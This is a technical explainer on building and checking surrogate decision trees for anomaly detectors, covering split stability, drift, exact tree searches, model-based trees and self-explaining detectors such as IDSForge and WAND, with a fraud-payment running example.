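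The 2018 version compares splits by the Gini index. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the test to any average loss, including the squared error of a regression tree. For the choice between splitting on night and splitting on new device, d is 0.00032 and σ is about 0.0159. With 500 foreign payments, p is 0.37, so a fresh sample would reverse the choice more than a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 13,300 foreign payments, 27 times as many as the bank used. A bank can score more real payments instead of artificial ones, which avoids the risk of choosing a split on combinations that never occur.

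The 2018 study tested the method on eight data sets. For each, the team trained a random forest, left it unchanged and fitted 100 trees to it, each with up to five levels of splits. They compared their method with trees grown from a single batch of artificial records nine times the size of the training data. Two trees counted as the same only if all their variables and cut-offs matched.

| Data set | Different trees, single batch | Most common tree | Different trees, with the test | Most common tree |
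|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

With a single batch, almost every refit produced a new tree, even though the forest never changed. The test made the trees much more stable, but on half of the data sets the most common tree still appeared in 30 or fewer of the 100 refits. The test also needed up to 500,000 records per split, while the questionnaire data had only 836 real records. Trees built with and without the test agreed with the forest about equally well, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed the difference in stability.

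Part of the remaining variation comes from the number of splits. A tree with five levels can have up to 31 splits, and the tolerance in these experiments was 10% per split. If each split had exactly a 90% chance of recurring, independently of the others, a tree with 31 splits would recur in full only 4% of the time, compared with 73% for a tree with three splits.

The 2022 method compares whole trees instead of testing one split at a time. It grows 100 candidate trees on separate artificial samples, groups those that use the same variables in the same positions, and tests whether the best group would rank first again. With three levels, the share of refits with the most common structure rose from 44% to 100% on the mammography data and from 11% to 94% on the breast cancer data. The original test reached only 14% on the breast cancer data, compared with 69% in 2018, but the cap was 100,000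 records instead of 500,000 and the noise was different. With seven levels, the new method no longer helped on the breast cancer data either.

The breast cancer data show why so many more records are sometimes needed. The variables include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are almost interchangeable. Without the test, the most common tree structure split first on radius, and the second most common split first on perimeter.

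### Two levels of stability

In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) instead choose each split by vote. At each node, their algorithm draws a fresh batch of artificial records from the region the node covers, labels them with the black box and fits a single split. It does this about 100 times, then adopts the most common variable and the most common cut-off for that variable before moving to the nodes below. This order matters because an error in a cut-off near the top of the tree changes which records reach the lower nodes, which can change both the variables and the cut-offs chosen there.

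First-level stability is the share of repetitions that choose each variable. Second-level stability is the distribution of cut-offs for the chosen variable. In a simulation with a random forest as the black box, eight of the nine splits had a first-level stability of 100% and the other had 97%. This was an easy case because there were only two variables to choose from.

Lu and Lee also derive an approximate 95% interval for a cut-off. If a variable runs from a to b and the n artificial records cover this range evenly, the interval is the estimated cut-off plus or minus 3(b − a)/(2n). For amounts between €0 and €1,000, 1,500 records would locate the cut-off to within €1. They checked the formula on a score that jumps at a single point, and it should not be used more widely. If the score rises steadily with the amount, the best cut-off depends on the mean scores on both sides, which are much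 less precise, and the interval for 1,500 records is closer to plus or minus €15.

Voting can make a close contest between splits look settled when testing would not. If night wins two thirds of the repetitions, it will win a vote of 100 almost every time, so the printed tree will look stable. Under the test, night and new device could not yet be separated. Anyone who uses voting should therefore print the vote shares next to the split. Neither method can settle an exact tie, like the one between "night" and "branch closed" in the earlier example.

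A tree that stays the same on new data can still have branches that no real record reaches. Lu and Lee's tree for a support vector machine trained on Boston house prices had two such branches. Both methods also hold the black box fixed, so they don't test whether the tree would change with a different model. On the same data, Lu and Lee's tree for a random forest relied most on social status, number of rooms and air pollution, while the tree for the support vector machine ranked crime second and did not have pollution in its top three.

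### A check with resampled data

A simpler check, which needs no artificial records, is to refit the tree on, say, 100 resamples of the training data with the same settings and run every version on the same held-out records. A bootstrap resample draws as many records as the original data set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. If records belong to episodes, the analyst should resample whole episodes.

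The amount of instability found depends on how much the data are disturbed. Edelhertz and colleagues mainly use the mildest disturbance, leaving out one record at a time. For the payments, this would find almost no instability, because no single omission puts new device ahead of night, and only three of the 1,000 produce a tie. In bootstrap resamples, new device is ahead of night about 25% of the time and tied with it about 17% of the time. If the software breaks ties at random, new device comes first in roughly a third of the trees.

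The analyst then compares three things.

**Variables.** In this example the root variable is country in practically every tree, so it helps to count separately which variable splits off the flagged records. Here that would be night in about 67 trees and new device in about 33. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) reviews several distances between trees that automate such comparisons. Some only count shared variables, which ignores cut-offs, and others penalise trees that differ only in the order of their splits.

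For each held-out record, the analyst calculates the share of trees that place it in an anomalous segment. The ten flagged payments would be at 100%, the two unflagged night payments at about 67% and the three unflagged new-device payments at about 33%, so the trees disagree only about those five unflagged payments. To compare two trees directly, the analyst can divide the number of records that both place in an anomalous segment by the number that at least one does. For the night and device trees, this is 10/15, or 67%, although their labels agree on 99.5% of all payments.

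**Fidelity.** The spread of R², recall and precision over the resamples shows whether the reported tree was typical or lucky.

Comparing trees by the variables they use can give a different result from comparing them by their predictions. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary regression trees with trees built from the most representative splits of a random forest. On most of 21 benchmark data sets, the representative trees were more consistent in their choice of variables, but the ordinary trees were more consistent in their numerical predictions and sometimes slightly more accurate. These trees predicted real outcomes rather than a detector's scores, but the same distinction applies to surrogates. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to interpret random forests and found that the methods that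 best matched a forest's predictions did not necessarily best match its use of variables.

If the variables change but the segments hardly do, the analyst can keep the tree and mention the alternative variable in the description, as in "foreign, by night (new device works almost as well)". If the segments change too, the lower splits are not reliable enough to interpret. Scoring more real records or cutting the tree back to its stable part would help.

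### When the data or the detector change

Resampling imitates drawing another sample from the same period. In use, a tree must also handle changes in the input records, known as data drift, and retraining of the detector.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied fraud detection on the IEEE-CIS data set of card transactions, using the earliest 60% for training and dividing the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 variables had changed significantly, but statistical tests found no change in how the variables related to fraud.

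The detector was an isolation forest. The ExIFFI method explained its scores by assigning each variable an importance based on the record's path through the forest. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a record's five most important variables with their medians from the training period and calculated the relative change in the score. A larger change means the explanation identified variables that have more influence on the score.

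For the original forest, this change fell from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the last, a decline of 9.1%. Forests retrained on single windows showed declines of 3.5% to 10.7%. Ozechi then tested the original forest's explanations on forests retrained with all the data up to each window. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones, but about 14 to 16 times the effect of variables chosen at random. The gap between old and new explanations was present in the first window and did not widen, which suggests that retraining weakened the old explanations more than the passage of time did.

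The study tests feature-importance explanations rather than surrogate trees, and it covers one data set and one type of detector, so its percentages don't measure how fast a tree loses fidelity. They do support linking each explanation to the version of the detector that produced it. The five most important variables accounted for only about 18% of the total importance, so a short tree might have trouble imitating this detector even before any drift.

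The direct test of a surrogate tree is to run the old tree and the current detector on new records and recalculate fidelity. Fidelity can drop for different reasons, and *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate them. It divides a change in a model's mean output into a part due to changes in the sizes of a tree's segments and a part due to changes in the means within those segments. It calls the second part, as a percentage of the whole change, "PercentUnexplained".

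If night payments in the original example rise from 10 to 50 in 1,000 while half of all payments remain domestic, the mean score rises from 0.255 to 0.275. In the tree with three segments, the mean scores stay at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90 and only the sizes change, so the rise is fully explained. In the tree that splits only by country, the sizes stay the same and the foreign mean rises from 0.41 to 0.45, so the whole rise is unexplained and only this tree needs refitting. The unexplained percentage can miss changes that cancel out in the overall mean, so it helps to check each segment's mean as well.

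If the organisation has retrained the detector, the analyst could find out what changed by fitting a regression tree to the new anomaly score minus the old one. The tree's segments would show which payments the new version scores differently. This adapts *DeltaXplainer*, a method from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), which trains one decision tree to predict where two models disagree. Comparing the old detector's tree with the new one's is a poor alternative, because some of the differences may be due to the instability of trees.

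### What should trigger a refit

An analyst can set the triggers when the tree goes into use:

- The organisation retrains or replaces the detector, or changes how it prepares the input variables.
- The threshold changes and the tree's target depended on it, as with labels or clipped scores.
- Recall or precision on new records falls below the agreed minimum by more than chance would explain. With 100 flagged records, a fall in recall from 90% to 85% is within the margin of error.
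- A segment's mean score or share of flagged records changes substantially while the detector stays the same.
- Records appear in a combination that the training data lacked, such as domestic payments at night.

Neither a change in segment sizes nor the passage of time is enough reason to refit the tree. Any refit can replace a variable with a near-equivalent, and readers will assume that the detector has changed. It is therefore better to first keep the old splits and recalculate the means, sizes and flagged shares from the new records. If that restores the required fidelity, the conditions people have learned can stay.

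## What to do when one tree is not faithful enough

If fidelity is still below the agreed minimum after the analyst recalculates the segment figures and refits the tree, the analyst needs a different tree or a different kind of model. The easiest fix depends on how the tree fails.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Low flagged-record recall | flagged records share a leaf with many normal ones | clip the scores, or split that leaf again |
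| High variance in one leaf | the score rises gradually with some variable | a linear model in the leaf |
| Too many segments | the detector reacts to a combination of variables, or the data contain several kinds of records | a combined variable, a better search or several trees |
| Even a very deep tree fails on held-out records | a variable is missing, or there are too few flagged records | more variables or more scored records |

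It makes sense to check the last row first, by fitting a tree with no size limit. If the bank records only whether a payment came after 18:00, the 30 unflagged and 10 flagged payments in the mixed segment from the earlier example look identical, and no algorithm can separate them.

Combining variables into one input can eliminate many segments. If a detector flags payments that exceed 90% of the account balance, its boundary is a sloping line in a plot of amount against balance. A tree that tests amount and balance separately has to approximate this line with a staircase, and every step adds a segment. The tree needs only one split if the ratio of amount to balance is an input.

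### Deeper trees and exact searches

Splitting only the leaf where the tree disagrees with the detector is usually better than adding a level to the whole tree, which can double the number of segments. In the tree that divides the 1,000 payments by country, splitting the foreign leaf into night and day payments raises recall of flagged records from zero to ten out of ten and adds one segment.

When a faithful tree is too long to read, an exact algorithm may find a shorter one. There are too many possible trees to try them all. With 80 variables and 39 cut-offs on each, there are 3,120 possible tests, and a full tree with three levels has seven places to put them, which gives about 3 · 10²⁴ combinations. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees*, use dynamic programming and bounds to avoid most of this search, and often find a provably optimal regression tree in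 seconds.

*Optimal Sparse Survival Trees* (2024) describes this kind of search step by step for trees that predict survival times. The algorithm starts with all records in one leaf and tries every split. It stores each resulting subset as a subproblem, with lower and upper bounds on the error of the best subtree for that subset. A subproblem is solved when its two bounds meet. If the bounds rule out any benefit from splitting a subset, the algorithm doesn't search its splits.

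Zhang and colleagues introduced a bound for regression trees that comes from k-means clustering of the scores, without using the input variables. The clustering divides the scores into k groups with the smallest possible variance within them. No tree with k leaves can do better, because a tree can form its groups only by testing the input variables.

An analyst can use the same calculation to show that an exact search is pointless, but not that it will succeed. For the payments, the best division of the scores into two groups has a weighted variance of 0.00245, the same as the country tree's, so a better search for two segments cannot help. In the example of new and existing customers paying online or in a shop, the best division into two groups has a variance of zero, but every tree with two leaves has a variance of 0.16.

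The main limit is the number of variables and cut-offs. Vidal and Ferry explain that these affect the computation needed for dynamic programming more than the number of records does. Coarser bins make the search faster but can hide rare anomalies, as in EADMNC. Algorithms based on integer programming accept more kinds of constraints but scale poorly to large numbers of records. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, which divides a map into segments with similar predictions, merges nearby records before the search to make the problem smaller, and bounds the resulting error. The proof of this bound assumes that a merged group can always move into a single segment, which the authors consider too restrictive for decision trees.

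Vidal and Ferry also describe decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. In the customer example, a diagram needs two final groups instead of four segments, because the two combinations that score 0.9 end in the same group. This helps when a tree is long because many of its branches repeat the same conclusion.

### Exact conversion of a tree ensemble

If the detector itself consists of trees, the analyst may be able to convert it into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Fidelity is then 100% and does not need to be estimated. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes how to search for the smallest such tree.

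The method collects every cut-off in the ensemble. Together these divide the space of inputs into cells, and the ensemble's output is constant within each cell. For example, two cut-offs on the amount and one on the hour produce 3 · 2 = 6 cells. The algorithm then works on boxes of neighbouring cells:

depth(box) = 0 if the ensemble gives one label throughout the box; otherwise the minimum, over all cuts, of 1 + max(depth(left), depth(right)).

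It stores each box's result so that it never solves the same box twice. The six cells in the example form 18 boxes. Ten variables with nine cut-offs each would give 10¹⁰ cells and about 2.5 · 10¹⁷ boxes. Vidal and colleagues used bounds to skip most boxes and solved many data sets of practical size, but they also proved that the problem is NP-hard. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

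The resulting tree can also be very deep, up to the sum of the depths of the original trees. For an isolation forest with 100 trees of eight levels, that limit is 800 levels. Vidal and colleagues found that real cases usually stay well below the limit, but they tested classifiers that decide by majority vote. An isolation forest has thousands of different cut-offs and a slightly different score in almost every cell, so converting its scores would hardly shorten the tree. Converting its flags would at least allow many cells to merge. The random forest in UNAD+ is better suited to this conversion because it predicts classes.

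Exact trees are also harder to read. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that born-again trees contain many regions that do not help to classify any samples. In the payments example, an exact tree would have to reproduce the detector's output for domestic payments at night, even though the data contain none. Vidal and Ferry suggest converting only the regions with data, which gives up the guarantee elsewhere. They also describe a less ambitious method that removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest. It keeps searching for an input on which the old and new versions disagree, and stops when none exists. The smaller ensemble makes identical predictions, but it is still not a single readable tree.

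### Several trees with L-STAIR

A single tree can also be too long because the data contain several kinds of records, each with its own anomalies. Wang and colleagues designed L-STAIR, the version of STAIR with several trees, for such data.

The algorithm starts with a few groups from k-means clustering and fits a STAIR tree to each of them. It then moves every record to the group with the lowest value of

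(tree's label − detector's label)² + λ · (distance to the group's centre)²,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A record therefore tends to join a nearby group whose tree labels it correctly. L-STAIR removes empty groups, divides any group whose tree has a low F1 score, and repeats the process until the overall F1 score is high enough.

Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm with two, four and eight starting groups. The table compares total description lengths, counted in variables, at an F1 score of about 0.8.

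| Data set | One STAIR tree | L-STAIR, best start | L-STAIR, worst start | Rules and groups, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 4,657 | 402 | 621 | 117 in 5 |
| SpamBase | 1,017 | 150 | 278 | 51 in 8 |
| Satellite | 442 | 70 | 209 | 18 in 2 |
| Thursday-01-03 | 957 | 440 | 479 | 169 in 11 |
| PageBlock | 50 | 25 | 67 | 20 in 8 |
| Pima | 12 | 10 | 27 | 6 in 2 |

The reductions in length on the larger problems are impressive. On Cover, even the worst start gave an explanation 87% shorter than the single tree. But the main results are the best of three starts, and Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that L-STAIR beat the other methods whatever the starting number of groups. Starting with eight groups, it produced a longer explanation than a single STAIR tree on PageBlock and Pima.

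The totals also leave out the description of the groups, which a reader needs to work out which rules apply to a record. If the bank fitted one tree to domestic payments and another to foreign ones, the result would be the familiar tree with three segments, and "domestic" or "foreign" would count as a condition. L-STAIR's groups depend on distances in all variables (57 for SpamBase), so they have no short description.

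A more serious problem is that the assignment uses the detector's label. Suppose one tree labels every record normal and another labels every record anomalous, both without any splits. With λ close to zero, each record would join the group whose tree is right about it, so the F1 score would be perfect and the total length zero even though the trees would explain nothing. The distance term discourages this, and plots for six of the data sets show mostly compact groups. But L-STAIR calculates its F1 score after moving the records, so the score may still be too high. An analyst should assign held-out records to the nearest centre without using the detector's labels before measuring recall and precision.

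A simpler alternative is to divide the data by something readers already know, such as business line or type of server, and fit a separate tree to each part. This may improve fidelity less, but readers can tell which tree applies.

### Linear models in the leaves

An ordinary regression tree predicts one constant per leaf, which suits a detector whose score jumps. If the score rises gradually, the tree needs many leaves to approximate the slope. Suppose shop payments are spread evenly between €60 and €140 and the score rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.90. Dividing this range into k equal segments leaves 1/k² of the variance unexplained, so an R² of 0.99 takes ten segments. A linear model fits the whole range with one segment, where the score is 0.10 plus 0.01 for every euro above €60, and shows directly that the score passes the threshold of 0.5 at €100.

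A linear model can even describe the 1,000 payments without any splits:

score = 0.10 + 0.30 · foreign + 0.50 · night.

The formula reproduces every score exactly. It also predicts 0.60 for a domestic payment at night, which would be flagged, although the data contain no such payment. A tree would instead leave that case undecided or hidden in a larger segment.

Model-based trees combine both ideas by dividing the records with splits and fitting a small model in each leaf. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms of this kind as surrogates. They differ mainly in how they choose the variable to split on:

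- SLIM tries every variable and cut-off, fits a model on each side and keeps the split with the smallest error.
- GUIDE fits one model to the whole node and tests whether the signs of its errors depend on a variable or a pair of variables.
- MOB tests whether the coefficients of the node's model change along the range of a variable.
- CTree also looks for changing coefficients, but uses a test that is better at detecting gradual changes than sudden ones. It chooses the cut-off by a test as well.

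Herbinger and colleagues simulated three situations, each with 1,000 training and 500 test records, and repeated every simulation 100 times. The black boxes were a statistical model with the correct form and XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees. In the first situation, the effect of one numerical variable changed smoothly with another. These are the results with XGBoost when the stopping rules allowed large trees:

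| Algorithm | Average leaves | Range | R² on test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 8 to 17 | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 8 to 17 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 11 to 15 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 11 to 17 | 0.990 |

All four were equally faithful, but the MOB and CTree trees varied less in size. With a stricter stopping rule, SLIM reached an R² of 0.963 with only 2.3 leaves on average. Gaining the last three percentage points therefore takes about 12 more leaves, which few readers would consider worthwhile.

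In the second situation, the slopes differed between four clearly separated groups of records. SLIM and GUIDE found the groups and always used exactly four leaves. MOB and CTree tended to split on the variable whose slope changed instead of the variables that defined the groups, so they needed more leaves and were still less faithful. The third situation mixed both kinds of effect. SLIM and GUIDE again had a slightly better balance of fidelity and size, while MOB and CTree were more stable. Herbinger and colleagues measured stability as the share of pairs of records that two trees either both keep together or both separate.

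"Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation" recommends SLIM or GUIDE for finding distinct groups, and MOB or CTree when numerical variables interact smoothly. It also recommends MOB if the analyst can decide in advance which variables define the groups and which belong in the formulas. For example, a bank might split by country and channel, and use the transaction amount in the leaf formulas.

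These recommendations rest on simulations with three or four variables and no anomaly detector. Every node also had to contain at least 50 records, which would prevent a separate leaf for the ten flagged payments. Here, as with an ordinary tree, R² can be high while recall is zero. With 80 variables, four leaves could have more than 300 coefficients, so the analyst would need a penalty that sets most of them to zero, which SLIM allows.

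Unlike the leaves of an ordinary tree, linear leaves also extrapolate beyond the training data. If the bank had only shop payments up to €90 to train on, an ordinary tree could never predict a score above 0.40. A linear leaf would correctly place the threshold at €100, but it would also predict a score of 9.5 for a payment of €1,000, although the maximum score is 1.

### Detectors that explain themselves

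Replacing the detector is the most disruptive option, because the organisation has to validate the new one and accept that it will flag different records. Two detectors from 2026 show what a replacement can offer.

IDSForge, by Fu and colleagues, describes normal network traffic with boxes and flags every connection that falls outside all of them. To form the boxes, a neural network trained on normal traffic outputs a lower and an upper limit on some of the variables for each connection. For a web connection with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 outgoing packets, the limits might be 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets.

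During training, a second part of the network has to reconstruct the original connection from any random point in its box, which keeps the box close to similar traffic. One term in the training objective widens the boxes to admit new normal connections, while another shrinks them towards areas with many normal connections. Without the shrinking term, the F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 fell by 27.5 percentage points. A final step merges overlapping boxes without changing the area they cover and turns them into rules for Suricata, a widely used network monitoring program. For each alert, the system shows the nearest box and the limits the connection violated.

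On six public data sets, IDSForge had F1 scores between 98.79% and 99.89%. The best of the seven other anomaly detectors in the study scored between 92.19% and 94.82%. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge scored 99.65%, and ET-BERT, a classifier trained with attack labels, scored 99.63%.

The test sets contained equal numbers of normal and malicious connections, so the F1 scores are higher than they would be in use. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge caught 99.64% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of normal connections. At those rates, about a quarter of IDSForge's alerts would be false if 1% of traffic were malicious, and about three quarters if 0.1% were.

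These boxes are also easier to use for checking one alert than for getting an overview of the detector. IDSForge has 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, although it uses only eight variables. An operator can check the nearest rule in seconds, but nobody will read the whole set to learn what the detector classifies as normal. Each server also has its own rules, so a new server needs its own normal traffic before it can have any. Updates only expand the accepted area, so an attack wrongly confirmed as harmless stays accepted until someone edits the rules.

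WAND, the detector in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026), instead projects the records onto 1,024 random directions and onto each variable separately. Along each direction, it measures how far a record is from the median, in units of the typical distance from it. Only the excess over a limit, about 4 for 1,000 records, adds to the score. The directions in which a record stands out are its "witnesses". To explain the score, WAND multiplies each variable's weight in those directions by the distance of the record's value from that variable's median, and adds up the results.

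Because a direction can combine variables, WAND can find a payment whose amount and account balance are each ordinary but unusual together. Diop tested this with artificial anomalies that broke the correlations between variables. WAND's ROC-AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.53 for ECOD, a detector that is easy to explain because it examines each variable separately. WAND's explanations of these anomalies were weaker, ranking the responsible variables with an AUC of at most 0.68, although this was the best result in the comparison.

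On 47 benchmark data sets, WAND had an average ROC-AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.762 for an isolation forest, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a subset of 16 data sets, the isolation forest scored 0.854 and WAND scored 0.821. WAND therefore adds explanations while detecting anomalies about as accurately as an isolation forest. Diop measured how quickly a record's score fell when its most important variables were set to their medians, and how quickly it recovered when they were restored. On this test, random explanations score about zero and the maximum is 1. WAND's explanations scored 0.63. SHAP, a common method that estimates each variable's contribution by querying the detector repeatedly, scored 0.52 and needed almost 10,000 queries per record.

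WAND explains one record at a time and doesn't group records into segments, so a bank using it would still need something like a surrogate tree to get an overview of what it flags.

### The dispute over surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on the exact regression trees described above, argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. As Vidal and Ferry summarise the objection, an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and another source of error. High average fidelity does not solve this, because an operator about to block a customer cannot tell from the rule alone whether the surrogate and the detector disagree about that customer. If a readable surrogate agreed with the detector everywhere, the organisation could run the surrogate instead.

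Defenders of surrogates can reply that detectors that organisations cannot easily replace still need auditing. A surrogate can reveal that the detector relies on an artefact or ignores a whole type of payment, and the auditor can then confirm the finding by querying the detector. An approximate tree is therefore useful for auditing, even if it would be a poor basis for blocking a customer.

Another reply is that a simple detector may miss anomalies. ECOD, for example, fails to detect broken correlations. Vidal and Ferry accept that interpretable models are preferable where possible, but write that more complex models predict better in many situations and that single trees are rarely competitive on difficult tasks.

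The results from 2026 weaken this second reply for network traffic. IDSForge outperformed every opaque anomaly detector in its comparison. Fu and colleagues found that a CART tree trained with attack labels reached an F1 score of 99.4% on eight variables, compared with 96.3% for a Transformer, a much more complex neural network. Readable limits on a few variables are evidently enough for these data. But the attacks in such data sets can be artificially easy to recognise, as noted earlier for CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that detecting exploits hidden in normal-looking connections would require inspecting the content, which their rules do not do.

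The same results also show that "interpretable" can mean very different things. IDSForge's explanation of an alert is exact, but its full set of rules is far too long to read. Being able to inspect a detector's parts does not guarantee a useful explanation of its decisions. An isolation forest consists entirely of readable splits, but the explanations Diop derived from them scored 0.03, hardly better than random.

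When a new detector's alerts will lead to costly action, it is reasonable to test a self-explaining detector first and choose an opaque one only if it finds important anomalies that the self-explaining one misses. A surrogate tree is suitable for finding problems with an existing detector, but explanations of individual decisions should come from querying the detector about the record in question.

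A compromise is to use the tree only where it is reliable. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models, in which readable rules handle some records and a black box handles the rest. They call the share handled by the rules "transparency". An analyst can similarly rely on a surrogate's high-fidelity leaves and explain the detector's output individually for all other records. In the tree that splits the payments by country and then by whether they came after 18:00, two leaves agree with the detector completely and contain 960 of the 1,000 payments. Transparency would be 96%, but all ten flagged payments are among the other 40. Analysts should therefore report transparency separately for flagged records, which is zero in this example.
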